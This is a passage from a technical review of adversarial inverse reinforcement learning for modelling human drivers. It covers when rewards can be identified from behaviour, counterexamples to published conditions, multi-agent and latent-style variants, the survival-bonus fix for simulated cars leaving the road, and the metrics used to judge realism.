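Suppose that we also observe a more impatient driver, who has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5. If the true reward is 1 for the right lane and nothing for the choice, this driver chooses right 62.2% of the time, which corresponds to a total preference of 0.5. The two drivers give two equations:

$$\text{choice} + 0.9 \times \text{lane} = 0.9, \qquad \text{choice} + 0.5 \times \text{lane} = 0.5$$

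The only solution is a lane reward of 1 and a choice reward of 0. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two policies determine a shared reward up to a constant if they come from different discount factors or different dynamics and the difference affects the states in a sufficiently varied way. Observing one driver in two cars would also be enough if one of the cars had reversed controls.

The proof assumes that we know both policies exactly. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.85, the second driver would choose right 70.1% of the time. If we measured 71.1% instead, the two drivers would look identical, and the equations would give a lane reward of 0 and a choice reward of 0.9. An error of one percentage point would therefore make us recover log π instead of the correct reward. Cao and colleagues warn about this kind of instability, which depends on how different the two settings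 are.

Discount factors are also difficult to use in practice because cameras cannot record them. Changes of vehicle or road surface look more promising for traffic data, but the driver must still want the same things in both settings, and people may well become more cautious on a wet road.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the requirement of "sufficiently varied" settings into a test a computer can run, and extended it to any number of demonstrators. The test stacks the dynamics of the settings into one large matrix and checks its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. For two demonstrators and n states, the rank must be 2n − 1, which leaves only the constant undetermined. All 100 of their randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions passed, as did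 a 100-square grid world in which the two demonstrators' moves missed their intended square at different rates. Small errors in the estimated dynamics can change the rank, so the researchers also calculated how accurate the estimates must be.

A known end to the drive can take the place of a second driver. Kim and co-authors showed this in 2021 for deterministic dynamics, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random ones. On the two-lane road, the lane chosen at the last step before the end doesn't matter, because the driver will receive no reward for being in it. A driver who likes the right lane then chooses at random, while a driver who likes choosing right still does so 71.1% of the time. Motorway recordings don't provide this evidence, because they stop at the edge of the camera's view and the driver's plans continue beyond it.

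### Restricting the reward to the state

AIRL normally learns from one set of recordings under one set of dynamics, so Fu and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on the state, which lets us restrict the learned reward in the same way. This restriction leaves only the top row of the table above. Rolland and colleagues found that a state-only reward is recoverable from one demonstrator under the same condition on the dynamics that makes a general reward recoverable from two demonstrators with different discount factors.

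Fu and colleagues' condition is that the dynamics are "decomposable", meaning that all states are linked. Two states are "linked" if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Links also chain together, so if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. The two-lane road meets this condition because a driver in either lane can reach both lanes in one step.

Their Theorem 5.1 concerns a true reward r(s) and a learned reward r'(s) that are both state-only and produce the same policy under decomposable dynamics. According to the theorem, r' is then disentangled, which means that it gives the same policy as r under all other dynamics as well. The proof first looks at what equal policies imply. In the maximum entropy model, two policies are equal if their Q values differ only by some function F(s) of the current state. Substituting this into the equations for Q and V gives

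$$r'(s) - r(s) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[F(s') \mid s,a] - F(s)$$

This is a shaping term with F as the potential. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either, and the expected potential of the next state must be the same for every action the driver could take. Fu and colleagues conclude that all the states reachable from s have the same potential. Since the links connect every state to every other, F must be constant, so the two rewards differ only by a constant.

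Theorem 5.2 states the converse, that a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. Fu and colleagues support it with an example in which an agent repeatedly goes from a start state to A or B and back. The true reward is +1 at A and −1 at B. A shaped version gives +1 for the action that leads to A and −1 for the action that leads to B. If the two actions swap effects, an agent that maximises the shaped reward goes to B every time.

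This example shows that one action-dependent reward fails. The theorem covers all of them, but as stated it is too broad because it includes rewards that depend on the next state. By the 1999 result, a shaped reward that depends on the actual next state gives the right policy under all dynamics, even though it isn't state-only. The theorem does hold for rewards that depend only on the state and the action. If the controls were disconnected so that every action led to the same next state, a driver with a state-only reward would have no reason to prefer any action. A learned reward that gives the same policy must then be equal for every action, so it can't depend on the action.

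Fu and colleagues also tested the restriction on small random problems with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 in a single state. The state-only version of AIRL recovered this reward, but the version that could also use the action returned a shaped advantage.

### Weather, and other things a driver cannot influence

Suppose a road alternates between tunnels and bridges at every step, whichever lane the driver chooses. From a tunnel, the car can reach either lane of a bridge, and from a bridge it can reach either lane of a tunnel. No state leads to both a tunnel and a bridge, so tunnels and bridges are not linked and the dynamics are not decomposable. This classification is correct because, even if the driver hates tunnels, no choice of lane avoids them, so the recordings can't show it.

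If we replace the tunnels with weather, and a fair coin decides at each step whether it is wet or dry, there are four states, one for each combination of lane and weather. Every state can lead to both kinds of weather in either lane, so all four are linked and the dynamics count as decomposable. But as with the tunnels, the driver can't influence the weather, so we can add any reward or penalty for rain without changing the policy.

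The proof of Theorem 5.1 fails at the step from equal expected potentials to equal potentials. That step is valid if each action leads to a single next state, but it may not be valid when the dynamics are random. Suppose we add a penalty of 5 for each wet step. The driver's expected future reward falls by 27.5 if it is wet now and by 22.5 if it is dry. These two values play the role of F. The next step is equally likely to be wet or dry in either lane, so the expected fall is 25 whichever lane the driver chooses. The expected values are therefore equal for all actions, as the proof requires, even though the potentials differ.

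The weather example doesn't contradict Fu and colleagues' separate proof that AIRL's g recovers the true reward, because that proof assumes deterministic dynamics. Theorem 5.1 has no such restriction. Cao and colleagues published a correction in 2021, pointing out that the original condition doesn't properly specify the role of the driver's actions and is insufficient on some readings. Their simplest counterexample is an agent with only one available action, whose behaviour reveals nothing about its reward even if all its states are linked.

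Their exact condition for state-only rewards is that only constant potentials have the same expected next value under every action. A potential that depends only on the weather also has this property, so the weather example correctly fails the condition. They also show that linked states are enough when either the dynamics are deterministic or each state offers at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states. The weather example has only two actions for four possible next states. Traffic probably falls much further short of the required number of actions, because the surrounding cars can do many things in the next second that the driver has little influence over.

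Behaviour can still reveal a state-only reward when transitions are random, as long as each action has its own effect on the chances of reaching each state. This becomes a problem when actions have too little influence on which state comes next.

The weather also hides preferences that do involve the driver's choices. One driver might value the right lane at 1 in all weather, while another values it at 2 in the rain and 0 when it is dry. Both have to choose a lane before they know the next weather, so only the average value matters, and both choose right 71.1% of the time. If the weather never changed, the first driver would still choose right 71.1% of the time, but the second would do so 86% of the time in rain and 50% in sunshine.

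AIRL would still return a single answer for the second driver. With perfect training, f must equal log π for every observed step, whatever the weather is at the next step. This forces both h and g to be the same in wet and dry weather. The learned reward is then 1 for the right lane in all weather, apart from a constant. It fits the recordings perfectly but gives the wrong prediction for a road where the weather lasts.

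### A rank condition that does not fix the problem

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the decomposability condition is too restrictive and hard to verify, and they propose a replacement. Their condition uses the matrix P of transition probabilities between states under the driver's policy, and the identity matrix I. They claim that AIRL recovers a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states.

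The weather example also satisfies this condition, but the reward for rain is still undetermined. From any of the four states, the next state is right and wet with probability 0.355, right and dry with 0.355, left and wet with 0.145, and left and dry with 0.145, so all four rows of P are identical. Multiplying P by any list of four values gives the same average four times, so P leaves a list unchanged only if its values are all equal. The rank of P − I is therefore 3, as the condition requires.

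The error is in the treatment of the unknown reward difference. Zhang and colleagues start from the same equation as Fu and colleagues, with b(s) for the difference between the learned and true rewards. They average it over the driver's actions, which gives

$$(\gamma P - I)F = b$$

They then solve this equation with b set to zero and conclude that F is constant. But b = 0 means the learned reward already equals the true one, which is almost what they set out to prove. In the weather example, b is −5 in the rain and 0 otherwise.

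Averaging over actions also discards the only useful evidence, which is that the original equation must hold for each action separately. That requirement excludes some rewards. After averaging, if the discount factor is below 1, the equation has a solution F for every b, so it excludes none. The rank condition tests whether the driver's path eventually settles into one connected set of states, and an agent with a single action can easily pass that test.

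Zhang and colleagues also prove that large random matrices satisfy their rank condition with high probability. They infer that AIRL's poor results in some transfer experiments come from the reinforcement learning algorithm used in training, not from the framework. The training algorithm may well matter, but meeting the rank condition doesn't rule out a fault in the framework, since a reward can satisfy the condition and still be wrong.

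### What this means for real drivers

Much of what people care about when driving depends on their actions. For example, hard braking is uncomfortable and steering takes effort. The penalty for hard braking that Bhattacharyya and colleagues added by hand reflects one such preference. A reward that depends only on the state cannot express these preferences directly if the state consists of positions and speeds.

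Sometimes the recordings show that no state-only reward can explain a driver's behaviour. Suppose the driver on the two-lane road still values the right lane at 1 but finds each lane change as unpleasant as losing 1 unit of reward. This driver chooses right about 92% of the time from the right lane and 60% of the time from the left. No state-only reward can produce that difference, because both lanes offer the same two next states, so the driver would choose right equally often from either. Cao and colleagues give a general version of this test. If no state-only reward fits, they suggest choosing the reward that depends least on the action.

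Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a driver can pass without having a state-only reward. The driver in the second row of the table, who values both the right lane and the act of choosing it, also chooses right 71.1% of the time from either lane. A state-only method would fit this driver perfectly with a lane reward of 1, twice the true value, and would wrongly predict 71.1% instead of 50% when the controls are reversed. The data can't correct this mistake because both rewards fit them equally well, and only the state-only assumption favours the wrong one.

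Including the previous action in the state lets a state-only reward penalise hard braking one step later, but it also brings back the original ambiguity. A reward of 1 for "having just chosen right" now counts as state-only. It fits the 71.1%, and with reversed controls it sends the car to the left lane. Similarly, a real driver may dislike either the deceleration or the effort of pressing the pedal. On a dry road these always occur together, but on ice the same pressure produces much less deceleration. Recordings from a dry road give little evidence about which of the two belongs in the reward, so someone has to decide.

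Drivers' behaviour can't reveal their preferences about things they never influence, whatever form the reward takes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable that evolves independently of the driver's actions and of the rest of the state. Adding more demonstrators doesn't help, even if the variable behaves differently for each of them. Overall traffic density on a short stretch of motorway is close to such a variable. A driver who hates congestion may drive through it exactly like one who doesn't mind it. The difference would appear only where the driver can avoid congestion, for example when choosing a route or a departure time.

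Restricting the reward to a few known features can help us recover it. Rolland and colleagues show this with a model of a company deciding how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. In that model, we can't recover a general reward, but we can recover it exactly if we know it is a weighted sum of three particular quantities. Driver models that use a short list of physical features can benefit in the same way. But if the list has no term for congestion, we are assuming that drivers don't care about it.

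### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judge ambiguity in the reward by its effect on the intended use. They treat both the behavioural data and the result we want, such as the best policy on a certain road, as functions of the reward. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result.

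Under the maximum entropy model, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by shaping and by a change called S'-redistribution. Redistribution shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, suppose a driver tries to merge and the car behind makes room half the time. A reward of 1 for every attempt has the same average as a reward of 2 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. The driver behaves identically under both rewards, as long as the car behind still makes room half the time.

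Neither kind of difference matters when the reward is used to train a policy under the same dynamics and discount factor. All the rewards that fit the recordings then produce the same ranking of policies, so a developer could use any of them to find the best policy or to decide which of two imperfect controllers better serves the driver's aims. If the model instead assumed that drivers always act optimally, the rewards that fit would have the same best policies but could rank the others differently. These guarantees require the recorded behaviour to follow the assumed model exactly, which human behaviour does not.

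The ambiguity does matter when the reward is used to explain a driver. The four rewards in the table above rank all policies for the normal car in the same order, but they describe drivers with different motives. Fitting the recordings more closely can't help us choose between these rewards.

Existing data can sometimes be enough to predict behaviour in a new vehicle or on a new road. Skalse and Abate show that there is no general guarantee, but Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for whether a particular change is safe. The test is whether observing a demonstrator in the new setting would narrow down the set of possible rewards any further. If it would not, every reward that fits the existing data already gives the right policy there.

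They tested this in a grid world with random wind that the demonstrators could not influence. They could not determine the true reward, however many demonstrators they added. But with four demonstrators, each facing a different wind pattern, any reward that fitted all four also produced the optimal policy under a new wind pattern. They suspect that the number of demonstrators needed depends on how many directions the wind can blow in.

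The two-lane road with weather is similar if we assume a state-only reward. Where it rains 80% of the time, the driver who values the right lane at 2 in the rain and 0 otherwise chooses it 81% of the time, against 71.1% for the driver who always values it at 1. Recordings from this place and from the original road together determine the value of the right lane in each kind of weather, which is enough to predict lane choices in any other climate. But we can't tell from them whether the driver minds the rain itself, so we can't predict which lane the driver would choose on a road where one lane leads out of the rain.

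## What has to be changed to make the method work in traffic?

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on single simulated agents that observed their whole state and had no other agents to react to. A driver sees only part of the scene, and the other people in it react and have their own preferences. Training in a traffic simulator is also unstable. The most important remedy is a reward for staying on the road, which researchers set by hand rather than learn from the recordings.

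### What the driver can see

On a motorway, a fixed list of numbers, such as the 51 used by Kuefler and colleagues, is enough to describe the scene. At a junction or roundabout, the number of relevant cars and the shape of the road keep changing. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore represents the scene as a set of objects within 30 metres of the car. Each vehicle has a size, position, heading, speed and speed limit. Each lane marking or road edge is a chain of short straight pieces, labelled with its type and whether it belongs to the car's assigned route. A neural network converts the objects into vectors, combines them according to their relevance to the car, and returns a probability distribution over accelerations and steering angles.

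This observation leaves out past positions, indicator lights and where other drivers are looking. It therefore doesn't contain the order in which cars arrived at an all-way stop, which determines who goes first. *Learning Human-like Driving Policies from Real Interactive Driving Scenes* (Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues, 2022) adds the last two seconds of each neighbour's track, but cars often wait at a stop line for longer than that.

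Missing information also distorts the reward. If people brake for a queue outside the observation, the discriminator can only learn that people sometimes brake on a seemingly empty road. The results on identifying rewards don't cover this case, since they assume that the observation includes the full state.

The 30-metre observation is agent-centred, meaning that the scene is described relative to each car's own position and heading. A right turn then looks the same at every junction, which helps learning. However, with 20 cars and 50 time steps, the network may have to process the same kerb 1,000 times.

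*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) later replaced this agent-centred encoding with an instance-centred one, in which every car and every piece of road has its own coordinate frame. The kerb's description is the same for all cars and never changes, so the network processes it once and reuses the result. To relate the kerb to a particular car, the network adds the distance between them, the direction and the difference in heading. The new models processed up to 11.9 times as many driver decisions per second as the agent-centred ones and performed better on roads from another dataset.

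In this version the policy sees 50 metres ahead but the discriminator sees only 30, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in about two seconds. The discriminator therefore can't directly reward a sensible response to a queue 40 metres away. The policy can still learn to brake for the queue if failing to brake lowers its reward later.

### Drivers who react to each other

If every simulated car learned its own policy, each car's environment would keep changing as the others learned. Konstantinidis and colleagues reduce this problem by giving every car a copy of the same policy, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues did in PS-GAIL. Each car treats the others as part of its environment, and the shared policy learns from all of their experience. Training a policy against copies of itself is called self-play. Each training round has about 880 cars and up to 50 steps per car, which gives the policy up to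 about 44,000 decisions to learn from.

Sharing a policy makes training practical, but it doesn't define what "roughly optimal" means for a group. The best action for one driver depends on what the others do, so a theory of rewards for several drivers needs an equilibrium, a situation in which each driver's behaviour is a suitable response to everyone else's. The best-known version, Nash equilibrium, requires every driver to respond perfectly. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) replaces it with a "logistic stochastic best response equilibrium", because human mistakes are part of the maximum entropy model.

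Suppose two cars reach a narrow stretch of road together, and each driver can go or yield. A driver gets a reward of 1 for going while the other yields, 0 for yielding, and −3 if both go. We give both drivers a provisional choice and let them take turns reconsidering. Each time, the driver picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, given the other driver's current choice. A driver then goes 73% of the time if the other is yielding, but only 5% if the other is going.

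After many turns the frequencies settle at the equilibrium. Exactly one car goes 83% of the time, both yield 15% of the time, and both go 2% of the time. If the drivers chose independently, knowing only how often the other tends to go, both would go about 14% of the time. The equilibrium therefore assumes a good deal of coordination.

Yu and colleagues infer the rewards by looking for those that make each recorded action likely, given what the other agents did at that moment. This avoids calculating joint probabilities for the whole group. In practice, each agent has its own AIRL discriminator. Each agent's learned policy chooses actions based on the state alone, so agents can coordinate only by reacting to each other at the next step.

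Multi-agent AIRL was tested on simulated games with two or three agents, which are much simpler than a junction with twenty cars. The demonstrators were trained on known rewards. In a navigation task for three agents, the demonstrators scored −43.2, multi-agent AIRL −47.5 and a multi-agent version of GAIL −52.8. In a competitive game, the average correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.69 for multi-agent AIRL and 0.45 for GAIL.

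The method also assumes that the demonstrators are in a unique equilibrium, so each must correctly anticipate how the others behave. If a visitor from abroad left a large gap because they wrongly expected other cars to cut in, the method would infer a preference for large gaps.

### Drivers with different styles

A shared policy models all drivers as having the same driving style unless it has some way to distinguish them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had already seen imitated styles drift towards an average.

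*Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables* (Gruver, Song and colleagues, 2020) keeps one reward function and one policy but gives both an extra input, z, which represents the driver's style. The recordings contain no style labels, so an inference network estimates z from each recorded track. The policy must reproduce the track using that z, which makes z more likely to carry useful information. The discriminator also receives z, so it can assess whether an action is realistic for that kind of driver. Drawing z from a normal distribution gives a new simulated driver.

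On the highD motorway recordings, adding z reduced the average distance from the recorded position from 5.03 to 4.93 metres, and the final distance from 5.68 to 5.61 metres. These improvements of 10 and 7 centimetres, reported without any measure of spread, are weak evidence that the model had captured driving style. Since the inference network takes a whole track as input, z might also encode something about the trip, such as an upcoming lane change. A driver who moves right to take an exit would then appear to have a different driving style from one who stays on the motorway.

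### When the discriminator is too good

Telling simulated driving from real driving is easier than learning to drive. Koeberle and colleagues describe how the discriminator soon classifies every simulated step as fake with near certainty. The surrogate reward then stays low whatever the policy does, so the policy can no longer use it to improve.

During training, the policy picks actions with a lot of randomness so that it can explore and find better ones, which makes the simulated car's acceleration and steering jittery. A discriminator can learn to distinguish simulated from human driving by this jitter alone. Konstantinidis and colleagues therefore add random noise to the recorded human actions before showing them to the discriminator, using the same standard deviation as the policy's own randomness.

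The drawback is that the policy now imitates a noisier driver than the one in the recordings. Taken literally, the recipe also makes an exact match impossible. Human actions already vary in any given situation, so with the added noise they vary more than the policy's do. If the policy becomes more random to match them, the added noise grows too. The noise also affects the reward, because AIRL infers weaker preferences from less consistent choices.

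Koeberle and colleagues instead limit how much information the discriminator can keep about each situation and action. On a merging road from the INTERACTION dataset, this reduced the average position error over 15 seconds from 7.5 to 5.34 metres. The improvement was smaller at an intersection and negligible at a roundabout.

### Building traffic rules into the discriminator

Another way to help the policy is to tell it some things about driving in advance. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving via Augmented Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for lane changes. They defined four terms: 15 for a successful lane change, −30 for a collision, −1 for entering another car's safety margin and 0.3 for moving sideways. Each has a weight that starts at 1 and changes during training. The weighted sum is added to f inside the discriminator:

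$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a) + w \cdot r_{\text{sem}}(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a) + w \cdot r_{\text{sem}}(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here r_sem is the list of four terms and w is the list of weights. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the terms only to the policy's reward, but that helped very little. They suggest that this is because the discriminator stays unchanged, so the policy and the discriminator no longer match.

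The policy chose which gap to aim for and whether to start moving across, and conventional controllers did the steering and braking. The experts were rule-based simulated drivers, not people, and they had full access to the rules governing the surrounding cars.

| Driver | Total reward | Success rate | Steps from instruction to completion | Steps of sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 15.67 | 95.5% | 77.4 | 55.6 |
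| AIRL | 17.58 | 99% | 67.5 | 52.5 |
| Augmented AIRL | 22.12 | 100% | 65.6 | 58.3 |
| Rule-based "expert" | 24.21 | 100% | 67.7 | 58.2 |

Ordinary AIRL came closer than the augmented version to the expert in the number of steps from instruction to completion, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the augmented version was best on every measure. Ordinary AIRL also succeeded 99% of the time. The augmented version's largest gain was in total reward, a hand-written score for safety, efficiency and comfort. Its added terms partly duplicate that score, so some gain was to be expected.

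The trained weights don't show what the demonstrators valued. The function f can represent the same four terms, so it can cancel or duplicate any weight without changing the discriminator. And if the demonstrators never crash, their driving shows that the penalty for a collision is large, but not how large.

### Why the simulated cars left the road

The surrogate reward is negative whenever D is below one half, which is most of the time if the discriminator recognises simulated steps well. In Konstantinidis and colleagues' simulator, a car that leaves the road is removed and receives no further rewards. When they trained drivers with the original AIRL reward, the cars drove off the road immediately because this ended the penalties.

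For example, suppose the surrogate reward is −0.5 at every step, which corresponds to D ≈ 0.38. With their discount factor of 0.95, a full drive of 50 steps has a total of

$$-0.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.95^{50}}{1 - 0.95} \approx -9.2$$

A car that leaves at the first step receives a penalty of only 0.5. Leaving would be the better choice even if the discriminator were 99.9% certain that the exit was simulated, which would raise the penalty for that step to 6.9.

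Konstantinidis and colleagues solved the problem by adding a constant c = 5 to the surrogate reward. Each step in the example is now worth 4.5, so the full drive totals about +83, while an immediate exit is worth at most 4.5.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, had already traced the problem to the rewards after an episode ends. AIRL implicitly sets these to zero, so when every other reward is negative, the policy does better by ending the episode sooner. The effect is strongest early in training, when the discriminator can most easily tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's.

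*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which agents with positive rewards may avoid finishing a task to keep collecting reward, and addresses it by shifting the rewards below zero. The bonus could have a similar effect in traffic, because Konstantinidis and colleagues' simulator also removes cars that reach the end of their route. Unless training treats an arrival differently from a crash, a car near the end of its route can collect more reward by slowing down.

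### Does the constant change the optimal behaviour?

In this simulator, a car's driving determines how long it lasts, so adding a constant to the reward at each step can change which behaviour is optimal. Konstantinidis and colleagues state that the constant encourages survival without changing the optimal behaviour with respect to the discriminator. That would be true if every drive lasted 50 steps, because the constant would then add the same 92.3 to each total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) also includes a warning about the exception for drives of varying length.

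The theory of reward shaping leads to the same conclusion. Adding 5 at every step is equivalent to shaping with a potential of −100 in every state, since 0.95 × (−100) + 100 = 5. However, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that shaping can alter the optimal policy if episodes end in states with a nonzero potential. If we set the final potential to zero, as the theory requires, the bonus on the last step before removal becomes 100 instead of 5. This would make up for all the bonuses the car loses by crashing, so the cars would have the same reason to leave the road as before.

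The constant works because this reward is missing, which makes the constant act as a penalty for being removed. The penalty is up to 100 in an endless drive and about 72 when 25 steps remain.

The penalty also changes which policy is best once f is correct. The original AIRL reward has no bias at that point, because the expected future total, including the randomness bonus, is zero in every state, so being removed brings neither a gain nor a loss. But the original reward can be biased during training, before f is correct.

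Suppose people take a tight gap half the time and otherwise wait, and taking it leads to a collision 1% of the time in the simulator. With a correct f and no constant, the best policy also takes the gap half the time. With c = 5, a collision at the start of the drive removes about 87 in future bonuses, so a 1% chance of collision lowers the expected return from taking the gap by 0.87. The best policy then takes the gap only 29% of the time.

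If the discriminator keeps training, it will detect that tight gaps are too rare and push the policy back towards them. But this push disappears when the policy matches the recordings, while the bonus remains, so the policy should remain somewhat too cautious. The effect is probably small in most situations, because people rarely crash and the recordings already favour safe driving.

Kostrikov and colleagues avoid the need for a hand-chosen constant by adding an explicit "ended" state to the recorded and simulated episodes and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this doesn't handle tasks with several kinds of ending. Traffic is such a task, since a car can arrive or crash, and a single "ended" state would give both outcomes the same reward.

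### An offset that adapts

A fixed constant also makes it hard to compare models. A weak discriminator gives higher surrogate rewards than a strong one, so with the same c it leaves the policy with a stronger incentive to survive. In their later paper, Konstantinidis and colleagues therefore recalculate the constant in each training round n:

$$c(n) = \tilde{r}_{\text{target}} - \tilde{r}_{\text{mean}}(n)$$

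Here r̃_mean is the average surrogate reward of the simulated steps, and r̃_target is the average that the designers want. If the average is −0.5 and the target is 9, the offset is 9.5. If a better discriminator lowers the average to −3, the offset rises to 12. The offset doesn't disappear as the policy improves, since even with a perfect match, where the average surrogate reward is zero, it would still be 9 per step.

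To choose the target, Konstantinidis and colleagues tried every odd number from 1 to 39, with five training runs for each. Higher targets generally led to fewer collisions and fewer cars leaving the road, with most of the improvement at the low end. The position error also fell at first, since a car that stays on the road can stay closer to the recorded one, but it rose again beyond a certain point. On the DeepScenario recordings this happened at a target of 9, and they conclude that robustness then starts to take priority over realism. They used 9 for DeepScenario and 33 for INTERACTION.

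The error may rise because policy training rescales the advantages to a standard range. If the difference between surviving and crashing becomes very large, the finer differences that the discriminator detects then count for less. The two targets also differ by a factor of more than three, so designers can't simply reuse one dataset's value for another.

### How much of the safety comes from the bonus?

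The most direct evidence comes from an older agent-centred model that Konstantinidis and colleagues trained both with c = 5 and with the adaptive offset. With the offset, the share of road users that collided fell by roughly 40% on DeepScenario (from 2.64% to 1.56%) and 60% on INTERACTION (from 1.88% to 0.77%), while the position error changed little. The chosen targets are well above the average reward that c = 5 gives, so the improvement may simply come from a larger bonus. Training with a fixed constant of similar size would show whether the adaptation itself matters.

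We can't measure the bonus's full contribution by removing it, because without it the cars drive off the road. Koeberle and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial training also makes driving safer without a survival constant. Their GAIL driver, trained on the same surrogate reward formula as AIRL, collided in 30% of merging episodes, compared with 75% for behavioural cloning. Adding a collision penalty and a small reward for moving forward reduced GAIL's rate to 10%. The same additions helped much less at the roundabout (41% to 37%) and the intersection (28% to 26%). The other cars in these tests replayed their recorded tracks and couldn't avoid the learned driver, which probably raised all the collision rates.

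An agent can learn a good deal from a survival reward alone, without any demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper with an untrained GAIL discriminator that returned 0.5 for everything, so the hopper's only reward was a constant for each step it stayed upright. It reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learned rewards, warns that such a bias makes an algorithm look better than it is when the bias happens to match the aim of the task. Driving is such a task, because a car that tries only to last as long as possible will also avoid crashes.

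It is less clear how much the added safety reduces realism. *Analyzing Closed loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* (Bitzer, 2025) notes that the effect of explicit collision-avoidance rewards on other aspects of realism is unknown. The rising position error at high targets shows that some realism is lost. Since a hand-set bonus accounts for a substantial part of the low crash rates, those rates are evidence that the whole training procedure produces safe drivers, but not that AIRL has learned how much people care about avoiding a crash.

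## How closely do the learned drivers match real ones?

In ten-second simulations of junctions, merges and roundabouts, recent AIRL drivers finish on average seven to eight metres from the road users they imitate, and well under 1% of the vehicles collide. Behavioural cloning is sometimes almost as accurate in position but crashes far more often. Most of this difference seems to come from training in closed-loop simulation, because methods that infer no reward also crash much less than cloning.

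### One recording, many possible drives

Most tests start from a recorded moment, let the model drive, and measure how far each simulated car is from its recorded counterpart. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over the whole simulation, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end. Some researchers instead report the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the mean squared distance, which gives large errors more weight.

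These measures all compare the model with a single recorded drive, although the same driver might have acted differently in the same situation. On the two-lane road, a perfect copy of the driver chooses the right lane 71.1% of the time, whatever the driver did in the recording. It therefore matches the recorded choice at 0.711² + 0.289² ≈ 59% of steps. A policy that always chooses the right lane matches 71%, so it scores higher despite being less realistic.

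The kind of average matters too. Suppose a driver at an all-way stop goes at once half the time and otherwise waits, and the two outcomes are 30 metres apart after ten seconds. We can compare three models of this driver:

| Model | Mean error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Goes half the time, like the driver | 15 m | 21.2 m |
| Always goes | 15 m | 21.2 m |
| Always stops halfway | 15 m | 15 m |

The mean error is the same for all three, but the RMSE is lowest for the car that stops in the middle of the junction. Displacement error is better evidence of realism in situations where drivers have little choice.

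How closely a learned driver matches a real one also depends on the length of the simulation. In the motorway tests by Kuefler and colleagues, BC was more accurate than GAIL for about two seconds and less accurate after that, so the two models can rank differently in short and long tests.

One remedy is to simulate each scene many times and estimate how probable the recorded drive is among the results. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark that Rahmani and colleagues followed for their survey, scores simulated traffic this way. The AIRL studies discussed below report no scores on it, so their results don't show how AIRL would rank against the challenge's leaders in 2025 and 2026.

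### Crashes, actions and reactions

The collision rate is usually the share of vehicles that hit something during the simulation, and the off-track rate is the share that leave the road. These rates can catch failures that position error misses, since a car only two metres from its recorded position may overlap another car. But a low collision rate doesn't show that a car drives like a person, because it can also avoid crashes by driving unrealistically slowly.

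An off-track rate of zero is not always the right target. In one set of drone recordings from the company DeepScenario, 0.83% of the real vehicles count as off-track, and Konstantinidis and colleagues attribute such errors largely to noise in the annotations. Their best AIRL driver had a lower off-track rate, 0.57%, but this can't mean that it drove more like a human than the recorded people did.

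Action distributions show how often each acceleration or steering angle occurs, so they reveal jerky driving that barely changes a car's position. Bitzer compares histograms of speed, acceleration and the number of lane changes using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical histograms and grows as they become less alike. A histogram doesn't record when each action happened, so a model that brakes as often and as hard as people do, but at random moments, would get a perfect score.

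A model can also choose the wrong manoeuvre but carry it out as a human would. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022) therefore check separately which manoeuvre a model chooses (tactical behaviour) and how it carries it out (operational behaviour). They applied the check to an IRL-based driver model they had replicated from an existing controller. Its tactical behaviour was correct in only 40% of predictions, and its operational behaviour didn't match that of the people observed. This result concerns one model, but the AIRL studies below don't include a comparable check.

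*Data-driven Traffic Simulation*, a survey by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), lists realism, reactivity and diversity as qualities to look for in simulated traffic. Reactivity is the hardest to test against recordings, because a recording doesn't show what nearby drivers would have done if one car had driven differently.

In February 2025, Konstantinidis and colleagues simulated an all-way stop where one car wanted to turn right and an oncoming car wanted to turn left into the same exit. When the learned model controlled every car, the right-turning car went first, as it had in the recording. The researchers then made that car brake for five seconds. The oncoming car went ahead instead, which let another car set off earlier. This response is plausible, but it can't be checked with displacement error because there is no recording of that junction with the right-turning car braking.

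### AIRL on recorded junctions and roundabouts

Researchers at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, and their university partners have run the longest series of AIRL experiments on real traffic. *Modeling Driver Behavior using Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sackmann, Bey and colleagues, 2022) was the first. In 2024, Konstantinidis and colleagues followed with a version that represents the scene as a graph. According to their February 2025 paper, both studies showed that AIRL can imitate human drivers, and both used the survival constant and the added action noise.

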